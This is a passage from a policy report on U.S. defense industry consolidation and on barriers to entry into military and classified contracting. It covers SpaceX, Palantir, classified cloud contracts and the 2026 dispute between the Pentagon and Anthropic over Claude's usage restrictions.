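Mullins argues that the dinner only sped up a process already under way, though many accounts treat it as the cause of the mergers. Martin Marietta, for example, had announced its purchase of General Electric's aerospace division in November 1992. Mullins also cites a 1989 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which estimated that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from about 118,000 to 38,000 between 1982 and 1987. Military spending was high in those years, but American manufacturers were losing commercial business to foreign competitors.

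The Department of Defense puts more weight on budgets. It cites a 2018 study in which defense mergers totaled an average of $10 billion to $11 billion a year when spending was falling, but $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 11, 2001. It also blames cheap credit and the long gaps between major weapons programs. A company that loses one competition may be unable to keep its designers employed until the next.

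Economists who have tested these explanations tend to favor causes outside the Pentagon. In *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s*, Brady and Greenfield (2010) looked for structural breaks, or abrupt changes in how a data series behaves. They found that the breaks in the defense data roughly matched changes in the wider economy, including its merger trends, and concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's explicit approval. Earlier work by Nayantara Hensel, which Mullins also cites, found that defense mergers tracked mergers across the economy more closely than they tracked military spending.

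These tests cannot fully separate the causes, because defense budgets were falling while companies across the economy were merging. The timing helps a little, because a gradual decline in spending does not by itself explain a sudden rise in concentration. In Carril and Duggan's data, contract spending declined smoothly from the mid-1980s, but the top five contractors' share stayed roughly constant for nine years and then began to climb quickly in 1994. The most likely explanation is that budget cuts gave companies a reason to merge, while the merger boom and the government's encouragement determined when they did.

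Government permission mattered by the end. Augustine recalls that antitrust officials were making the General Electric deal difficult, and that he told Perry to get them "with the program" if he wanted consolidation. The officials then allowed the deal. When officials changed their minds about consolidation in 1998, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman did not merge.

### How the mergers changed contracting

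Carril and Duggan's study is the most careful work on how the mergers affected military purchasing. It uses 4.3 million contract actions from fiscal years 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 markets such as guided missiles, aircraft and medical services. The five largest contractors' share of all contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000.

Checking whether concentrated markets have less competitive bidding could be misleading, because concentration and weak competition can have the same cause. For example, if one company invents a much better radar, it will win more business, and officials may stop asking for rival bids.

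Carril and Duggan avoided this problem by using the fact that the same merger affected some markets much more than others. When two companies with market shares of *a* and *b* percent merge, the HHI automatically rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.62 percent of the guided missile market and Martin Marietta had 4.86 percent, so the predicted rise in the index was 2 × 21.62 × 4.86, or about 210 points. In the market for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent but Lockheed had only 0.02 percent, so the predicted rise was about one point. Over the following year, the index actually rose by about 400 points in missiles and 60 in weapons. The study compares how contracting changed in markets with large and small predicted rises.

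In the paper's example, two companies that each hold 10 percent of a market merge, which raises the HHI by 2 × 10 × 10, or 200 points. The paper's estimates imply that the share of dollars awarded without competition, or after only one bid, then rises by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent.

The share of dollars in cost-plus contracts also rises, by about 5 percentage points from an average of 15 percent. Under these contracts the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. The contractor bears any overrun under a fixed-price contract, so the mergers moved some of the risk of overruns from companies to taxpayers.

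Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman abandoned a planned merger, and noncompetitive awards did not increase in the markets where the two companies overlapped. This is evidence against the possibility that companies merged in markets where competition was about to weaken anyway. A second check ran the same analysis on random, hypothetical mergers between top contractors. Only 4 percent of these gave a result as strong as the real mergers did for competition, and about 8 percent did for contract type, so the finding about cost-plus contracts is somewhat less secure.

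### Why costs did not clearly rise

Carril and Duggan looked for higher weapons costs in three ways and did not find them, although weaker competition and more cost-plus contracts should make weapons more expensive.

Spending fell in the markets most affected by the mergers, relative to other markets. This is weak evidence about prices, because the data do not include quantities and the Pentagon may have bought less. Officials also modified and terminated fewer contracts in those markets, which suggests that the contracts did not become more troublesome after signing.

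The most direct test of how the mergers affected costs covers 194 major weapons programs whose costs the Pentagon must report to Congress. Merging companies ran 118 of them and other companies ran 76. After the mergers, total costs in the first group were 1 to 2 percent higher than the comparison with the second group would predict, and annual cost growth was about 2 percentage points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough that the mergers could have raised total costs by more than 10 percent.

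The authors favor the government's buying power as the explanation. The government is the largest or only customer in many of these markets and provides about 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue. A contractor that overcharges on one program risks losing the next, and it has nowhere else to sell a fighter jet. The authors acknowledge that the mergers may also have made companies more efficient, and that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

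They raise two further doubts themselves. Contractors might have kept prices steady while cutting quality, for instance by doing less field testing. A few very large companies might also find it easier to capture the officials who award contracts. The data don't directly measure either.

Hunter and colleagues' results are less reassuring. In their contract data, both consolidation and weaker competition are associated with more frequent breaches of cost ceilings, but also with fewer terminations. These results are weaker evidence about cause because they don't rest on anything like Carril and Duggan's comparison of predicted rises in concentration. The Department of Defense says that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and program prices, but that consolidation brings other risks, such as weaker incentives to innovate.

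Buying power offers limited reassurance for AI policy because it protects a customer that buys most of an industry's output, and frontier AI companies also sell to businesses and consumers worldwide. If security-clearance requirements left only a few of these companies in the market, those other customers would have no comparable leverage.

### The Pentagon compared with other agencies

If clearances drive firms out of government work, the Pentagon should lose contractors faster than agencies that do little classified work. *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt, 2023) makes it possible to test this. It uses two decades of federal contract records, starting in fiscal year 2001, and gives detailed results for 2010 to 2019. The records all date from after the merger wave, so they are evidence about later entry and exit but not about what started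 the mergers.

The number of companies with Pentagon contracts fell 35 percent between 2010 and 2019, from 79,043 to 51,099. The number with any federal contract also fell 35 percent, but that count includes the Pentagon's contractors, which may exaggerate the similarity. The number of companies with federal contracts but none from the Pentagon in a given year fell just under 35 percent, from 95,536 to 62,551.

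The Pentagon's entry and exit rates are also close to those of the whole government. New companies made up 18 percent of the Pentagon's contractors in 2010 and 11 percent in 2019, compared with 19 and 11 percent for the whole government. Over the same period, the exit rate rose from 20 to 28 percent at the Pentagon and from 19 to 27 percent overall. Hyatt's counting method exaggerates both trends. A company that merely skipped 2020 is counted as an exit in 2019, and a company is counted as new only if it has had no contract since 2001, a test that gets stricter each year. But this affects the Pentagon and the other agencies alike, so the comparison between them is still valid.

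Something common to the whole government must therefore explain most of the decline. Shrinking budgets can explain only part of it, because the Pentagon's contract spending grew by 31 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2019, yet its number of contractors fell by another 16 percent. Hyatt also doubts that mergers explain all of it, and calls for more research on barriers to entry.

But the comparison is an imprecise test of clearances, because most Pentagon contractors don't need one. Even if each of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities belonged to a different company with its own Pentagon contract, those companies would make up only about a quarter of the 2019 total. If clearance rules had driven out a tenth of them, the total would have fallen by two or three percent, which could easily go unnoticed among the other causes. Some of the other agencies in the comparison, such as the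 Department of Energy, also do classified work. Hyatt's result counts against the idea that clearances greatly shrank the contractor base as a whole, but it is little evidence about the classified part.

Hyatt is also more optimistic about competition than the figures justify. In the study, competition is "effective" when a competitive solicitation attracts at least two bids. Excluding research and development services, 84 percent of the Pentagon's competed dollars in 2019 went to contracts that met that standard, slightly more than the 81 percent at other agencies. But these figures leave out contracts that officials never opened to competition. Hyatt's 2023 slides on the same data give the full breakdown, again without research and development services.

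| Share of contract dollars | Pentagon, 2010 | Pentagon, 2019 | Other agencies, 2010 | Other agencies, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more bids | 50% | 37% | 60% | 64% |
| Only one bid | 11% | 7% | 19% | 15% |
| Not competed | 39% | 56% | 20% | 22% |

(Some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The share of Pentagon contract spending that had at least two bidders fell by 13 percentage points in a decade, while the share outside the Pentagon rose slightly. The Pentagon came to rely much more on contracts without competition, even though it did not lose contractors unusually fast. Secrecy could contribute, since national security is one of the legal grounds for skipping competition, and so could buying more aircraft and ships that only one company makes.

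The average HHI, a measure of market concentration, was mostly just under 1,500 for both groups. It was slightly lower at the Pentagon, but without research and development services, the Pentagon was the more concentrated of the two. Hyatt describes markets with scores below 1,500 as unconcentrated, which was correct under the antitrust guidelines of the time, but under today's thresholds a market just under 1,500 is moderately concentrated.

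### What clearances can and cannot explain

Clearance rules did not start the merger wave. Companies had needed clearances for decades while dozens of prime contractors stayed in business. President Bush reorganized the system through Executive Order 12829 in January 1993, the year of the dinner, but the order's purpose was to replace overlapping agency rules with a single set. The companies that merged were also established military suppliers that already did classified work, so they did not disappear as separate firms because they couldn't get clearances.

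Carril and Duggan's tables suggest that mergers account for roughly three-quarters of the rise in concentration. The top five companies' share of contract dollars rose to 31.3 percent. It would have been about 29 percent if each merged company had kept its predecessors' combined share from 1990.

It is harder to establish whether clearances then kept new companies out. When a merger removes a bidder, others have a better chance of winning and may enter the market, which would partly undo the rise in concentration. Carril and Duggan found no sign of this through 2001. For every 100 points by which a merger should have raised the HHI, the index rose by about 127, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude some new entry. They suggest that the merged companies may have deterred other bidders. Falling budgets also made the market unattractive to new companies.

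Their study cannot show whether clearances contributed. It excludes contracts that the records mark as classified, because their details are secret and they make up only 1.4 percent of contract dollars. That share does not measure how much clearances matter, because a contract can appear in the open records and still require access to classified information. The remaining data probably include many such contracts, but the study cannot distinguish them from the rest.

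The mergers may plausibly have made the existing clearance rules more restrictive. A newcomer seeking a sponsor now had fewer large prime contractors to ask, and each sold a wider range of products, so the newcomer was more likely to be asking a competitor. This is an inference from the rules, and none of these studies tests it. Mullins names high barriers to entry and the deliberate protection of sensitive information as basic distortions of the defense market, but does not measure their effect.

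How much a clearance matters also depends on what the newcomer wants to sell. Heritage Foundation (2022) notes that a shipyard able to build submarines costs billions of dollars, and that any new contractor faces high compliance costs and a complicated bureaucracy. Compared with a shipyard, a clearance is a minor expense. A software company doesn't need to make that kind of investment, so the clearance can be one of its largest obstacles.

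## New entrants to military and classified work: SpaceX, Palantir and the cloud companies

The mergers of the 1990s left Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the only American companies launching the Pentagon's large satellites. In 2006 they put their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which gave the military a single supplier. SpaceX broke that monopoly within a decade. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won a place in Army intelligence software and the big cloud companies began to host classified data. All of them needed clearances, but their hardest fights were rarely about clearances.

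### SpaceX and the certification of rockets

Launch costs under ULA rose so much that the government adopted a new buying strategy in 2011, according to Defense Industry Daily. The Air Force would buy rockets from ULA in bulk, and it originally aimed to open 14 launches to competition in fiscal years 2014 to 2017. In December 2013, it finalized the bulk order for 35 rocket cores (a heavy rocket uses three) and sharply cut the number of competitive launches.

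SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, sued on April 28, 2014. In its *Complaint* (2014), SpaceX called the launch order unlawful and objected that it sent money to Russia's military industry, because one of ULA's rockets used a Russian engine. Two days later the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2014) issued a preliminary injunction that blocked further payments for the engines but not the launch order itself. The court lifted the injunction on May 8, in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. USA* (2014), after government departments advised that the payments did not violate sanctions on Russia.

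In its defense, ULA said it was the only "government certified launch provider" that met all the military's requirements, according to CBS News' *ULA defends 27-rocket 'block buy' contract*. The Air Force argued that SpaceX had known about the order and missed its chance to bid, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Requests Dismissal Of SpaceX Lawsuit, Says Company Missed Opportunity*. In July the judge refused to dismiss the case and moved it toward arbitration, as Knauth (2014) reports in *Judge Puts SpaceX's Launch Protest On Path To Arbitration*. The two sides settled in January 2015, before the court decided whether the order was lawful, and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

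The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket that May. Officials examine a rocket's flight record, design and manufacturing before certifying it, because one failure can destroy a satellite worth more than a billion dollars. Certification checks reliability, not security, but it creates a circular requirement much like the one in facility clearances. A newcomer needs successful flights to earn certification, and the military won't pay for most flights until the rocket is certified.

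SpaceX was able to qualify for military launches because other customers paid for its early flights. NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 for 12 cargo deliveries to the International Space Station, and commercial satellite operators also bought launches. The Air Force paid part of the cost of certification. General William Shelton, then head of its space command, estimated the effort at about $60 million and 100 people. SpaceX itself had spent about $390 million developing its first two rockets, a figure NASA checked, and was certified 13 years after its founding.

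### From challenger to dominant supplier

SpaceX won its first competitive military launch in 2016, for $82.7 million, after ULA declined to bid. In 2019 it sued the Air Force again because officials had left it out of awards for rocket development (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). SpaceX lost that dispute, but in August 2020 it and ULA shared contracts for more than 30 heavy launches (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). ULA received 60 percent of the missions and SpaceX 40 percent.

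SpaceX has since overtaken ULA. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) gives the expected division of the most demanding missions for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, then assigned SpaceX seven of the nine missions in the first annual round (Space Systems Command, 2025) and five of the seven in the second.

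| Company | Expected missions, 2025–2029 | Expected value | Missions assigned in the first two rounds | Price of assigned missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | 12 | $1.56 billion |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | 4 | $0.86 billion |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | 0 | – |

If these missions were divided as expected, their HHI would be about 4,100, compared with 10,000 when ULA was the only provider. The missions assigned so far are split 75% to 25%, which gives an HHI of 6,250. The gap may widen because the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX in October 2026, while ULA's new Vulcan rocket was grounded (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). ULA planned to resume flights in mid-November (Spaceflight Now, *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket*, 2026).

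SpaceX's strength outside the military market now limits what the Pentagon can demand of it. The company made 85 percent of all American launches in 2025, including launches of its own Starlink satellites, according to a Politico figure quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). SpaceX plans to replace Falcon 9 with the much larger Starship, which many military satellites were not designed to fit. When the Space Force recently tried to book three future missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them, according to Boggioni's *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (2026). Carril and Duggan thought that the government's buying power had kept prices down after the 1990s mergers, but that power is weaker over a supplier that can do without the government's orders.

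Certification has also held back SpaceX's rivals. The Space Force has used two completed flights as its standard for a new rocket. Vulcan was certified in March 2025, nearly six months after its second flight, according to The Spokesman-Review. Blue Origin had not completed a second flight in time for the 2026 assignments and had to wait for 2027. Jeff Bezos has put billions of dollars into the company since founding it in 2000, so money alone does not get a rocket certified quickly. The caution has some basis, since one of Blue Origin's large New Glenn rockets exploded on its launchpad in May 2026. But certification does not guarantee reliability, since Vulcan had booster problems this year after it was certified.

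For missions that can tolerate more risk, the Space Force has lowered the requirement to one successful launch. In July 2026 it added two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity, to this contract, bringing the number of eligible companies to seven. Each would receive $5 million for an initial assessment of its capabilities (Space Systems Command, *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers*). The Space Force also tripled the contract's ceiling from $5.6 billion to $17 billion (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Raises NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract Ceiling to $17B*). But SpaceX won 18 launches worth $1.6 billion under the contract that same month (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders for 18 Falcon 9*), and adding eligible companies does little for competition until more of them have a working rocket.

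### Palantir and the Army's habit of building its own

Palantir sells software that lets analysts search and connect large collections of data. When it sued the Army in 2016, it already had cleared staff and classified customers. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA set up, had invested in Palantir about a decade earlier and introduced it to intelligence analysts, so the company had something close to a sponsor.

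The dispute concerned the Distributed Common Ground System, the Army's main system for combining intelligence from different sensors. The Army wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the second version. Palantir could not offer its finished product because the solicitation asked for a development project. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before they commission something new.

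GAO, which hears contract protests as well as auditing agencies, rejected Palantir's complaint in May 2016, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Palantir sued at the end of June and won four months later, when the court barred the Army from going ahead until it had properly considered commercial products. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), the court reasoned that Palantir had repeatedly told the Army that commercial products could do the job, yet the Army researched only development projects, as if it had already made up its mind. The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2018 (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2018).

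Federal News Network considered the decision significant because no appeals court had previously ruled on a vendor's attempt to enforce the commercial-products law. The judges did not order the Army to buy Palantir's software, but any company with a finished product can now cite the ruling, including companies that could not have afforded to bring the case.

Palantir gained the most from it. In March 2018 the Army chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work on the system worth up to $876 million. It picked Palantir a year later, less than three years after the company sued to make the Army consider alternatives and 16 years after the company's founding. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts and related agreements into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though it did not commit to spending that much. Palantir is now the incumbent that a newcomer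 in Army data software has to displace.

### Classified cloud computing, from one winner to several

Amazon entered the classified market in 2013, seven years after opening its commercial cloud business. The CIA chose it to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies, under a contract designed for one company and worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM, a much older government supplier, had bid less and protested the award. GAO upheld part of the protest, but a federal judge ruled for Amazon that October, finding its offer so much better that IBM had no real chance of winning. Clearances did not protect IBM, because the CIA wanted a commercial product enough to bring its maker into classified work.

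The Pentagon then planned its own single-winner contract, called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon was the favorite, partly because it already ran data centers for secret and top-secret material. Some entry conditions were unrelated to secrecy. The Pentagon's use of the cloud had to be less than half of the bidder's total business, so that a surge in military demand would not overwhelm it. Only a company with a very large commercial cloud could meet this condition. The bidder also had to run at least three data centers with a federal security authorization for unclassified data.

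Google withdrew from the bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in 2018, citing its AI principles and saying that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. Oracle did not meet the data-center requirement and lost its court challenge. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, although it had less experience than Amazon with classified data. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021.

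| Contract | Award | Winners | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, Commercial Cloud Services | 2013 | Amazon | $600 million |
| Pentagon, JEDI | October 2019, canceled July 2021 | Microsoft | $10 billion |
| CIA, Commercial Cloud Enterprise | November 2020 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Not published; planning documents mentioned tens of billions |
| Pentagon, Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | December 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion, shared |

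The later contracts let agencies invite the winners to compete for each order. The number of suppliers rose from one to four or five mostly because the buyer decided to split the work. Google and Oracle won places on the Pentagon's 2022 contract without any general relaxation of the clearance rules. The National Security Agency, however, awarded a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion to Amazon alone in 2021, and awarded it to Amazon again in 2022 after Microsoft protested.

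One company may also receive most of the orders under a contract that four companies share. The market opened only to companies that were already among the largest in computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also hold well over half of the worldwide commercial cloud market, so the cost of data centers is a better explanation than clearances for why the classified market has so few suppliers. This matters to AI developers because many of them need one of these companies to run their models on classified data.

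### Who can afford to wait and sue

SpaceX and Palantir both changed how the government bought by suing it, with the same lawyer, Hamish Hume of Boies Schiller. A suit costs millions of dollars and antagonizes the customer. A company can take that risk if it has patient investors or income from elsewhere, as SpaceX did from NASA and commercial launches. Palantir had both, and investors had valued it at about $20 billion shortly before it sued. The twelve engineers with sonar software would have neither, and they could not wait through a year-long case.

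Wealth did not guarantee success, since IBM and Oracle could afford good lawyers and still lost. But it is hard to find a company that forced its way into these markets without rich backers, a substantial commercial business or the means to sue. Companies that gave up early left no court records, so entry was probably even harder than these cases suggest.

The leading AI developers have this kind of money, so security requirements are unlikely to keep them out for long. These cases are much less encouraging for smaller labs. The government could improve those labs' prospects by making the first step cheaper, and the evidence on what happens when it does is unusually good.

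### The Air Force's open competitions

In 2018 the Air Force began to run two kinds of competition side by side in its research program for small businesses. In conventional competitions, officials specified what they wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) measures how winning each kind of award affected companies.

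The study concentrates on companies near the award cutoff, because comparing all winners with all losers would mostly show that better companies do better. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went. A company just above the cutoff should therefore closely resemble one just below it, apart from having won. The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

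The main outcome is whether a company later received a Pentagon contract outside the small-business program, which is the only way for the military to put the technology to use. Howell and colleagues estimate that a conventional award changed the probability by −8.6 percentage points, which is not statistically different from zero. The effect of an open award was 20 points higher:

−8.6 + 20.0 = 11.4 percentage points

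About one in six companies in the whole sample received such a contract, so the effect is large, although the margin of error is wide. An open award also raised the chance of later venture-capital investment by 12 percentage points and of a patent by about 9. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seem to have made companies more likely to win another award from the same program, although that result is statistically weak.

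The size of the award cannot explain the difference, because the first open awards were worth about $50,000 and the conventional ones $150,000. Howell and colleagues think an open award let a company show the military a use for its technology that officials had not known about, and then show investors that a large customer was interested. About half of the later contracts came from parts of the Pentagon other than the Air Force, so the benefit was not limited to a good relationship with one office.

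The open competitions attracted different applicants, which alone could explain the result. Almost 10 percent of these applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent in the conventional competitions. But the effect on later contracts was about as large among 507 companies that had previously applied to a conventional competition. Within the conventional program, awards also led to more patents when the topic was less narrowly defined. Both findings suggest that the freedom to propose something new mattered apart from the difference in applicants.

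The Pentagon was therefore keeping out useful suppliers by the way it asked for proposals, and it could let some of them in cheaply. Palantir had sued over the same barrier, which the program removed without a lawsuit. The study cannot show whether easier clearances would have a similar effect, because none of the program's projects is classified.

The study's most successful example is Anduril, a maker of military drones and software. Its first federal contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build a new drone aircraft. But Anduril was not a typical small business, because it had venture capital and one of its founders, Palmer Luckey, had already sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook for about $2 billion.

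## Frontier AI companies on the Pentagon's classified networks

The leading AI developers entered classified work much faster than SpaceX or Palantir entered their markets. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by 2024 defense and intelligence agencies were using its Claude models. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a security risk and ordered Claude removed from its systems.

### The July 2025 awards

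On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for combat, intelligence and administrative work (CDAO, 2025). The four would then compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

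The announcement describes the four as leading American frontier AI companies but gives no selection criteria and names no unsuccessful applicants. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that each signed a two-year "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many procurement rules, and that OpenAI had received the first one as a pilot earlier that summer. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that such agreements cut red tape but are ideal for sweetheart deals. Most lists of leading American developers in mid-2025 would have included at least three of these companies, so the selection alone does not indicate favoritism. xAI was the most surprising of the four. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that xAI's Grok chatbot had recently produced racist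 and antisemitic comments after an update.

The Pentagon had previously spread its AI money much more widely. Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or about $2 million per company. The ceilings on the four July 2025 contracts total $800 million. This comparison exaggerates the change, because a ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the companies Fortune counted did many kinds of AI work besides training large models.

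### What it takes to run a model on a classified network

The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

Anthropic's route is the best documented, because the company later described it in court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude was authorized for unclassified work up to Level 5. Anthropic reached the classified networks through Palantir, which already had the contracts and the software that analysts used.

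The developer does little once its model is ready. It hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it before approving it for use. From then on, Anthropic cannot see the users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, it has to supply a new model, which is then tested again.

A smaller developer could therefore rent much of what it needs. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already sell accredited cloud computing to the Pentagon, and a company like Palantir can hold the contract and connect the model to military data. In principle, a developer that only hands over a model might not need to see anything classified. But its engineers would need clearances, which it could not rent, to examine a failure that involved classified data. It would also need a cloud company or prime contractor to agree to carry its model. Amazon,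 Microsoft and Google all develop their own models, so the smaller developer may again have to ask a rival for help.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. DCSA granted the facility clearance while these terms were in force.

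In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's new general AI portal. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Inside Government Contracts (2026) quotes him saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

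Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The California judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

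Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered companies doing business with the military not to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The same day, the Pentagon reportedly finalized an agreement with OpenAI for its classified networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed".

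Hegseth signed the formal supply chain determination afterward, on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had written the memorandum justifying it. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. In 2010, Congress wrote one of the two laws involved because it was concerned that foreign suppliers could sabotage military computer systems.

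### Each side's reasons

Michael argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He accused the company of seeking a role in approving operations, of using the negotiations for publicity, and of questioning how the military had used Claude in one operation. Hegseth argued publicly that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military decisions.

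Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that a promise to obey the law was insufficient because AI made possible forms of domestic surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth used two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

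| | Federal district court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The 2010 law on Pentagon supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures at issue | President's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked all three measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
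| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

The California judge found no support in the record for the sabotage argument. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, mostly because of the company's public criticism, but the judge ruled that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

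The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. Its majority held that officials had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered it the defense secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

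The Pentagon has a considerably stronger case for changing suppliers than for the designation. A military planner has good reason to avoid a product whose maker prohibits some uses, even if the maker cannot enforce the prohibition. That reason does not depend on finding that the maker might sabotage the product, and officials' behavior is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April, news reports said the NSA, which now runs the classified test for pre-release review, was beginning to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

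Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Going into December, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies and to contractors' commercial businesses, but the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

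The Pentagon started moving its classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of that work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier.

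### What the contract records show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of records on the four companies' contracts through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Many of the records are heavily redacted, and they include only one classified-network agreement, OpenAI's. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that all four original agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, report on their models' performance and forecast the risks of future models.

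These terms may matter more to competitors than the money, because they give the four companies early knowledge of the military's tests and a chance to shape its AI strategy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products' risks. The records show that the four companies had this access, but not whether the Pentagon changed any plan because of what they said.

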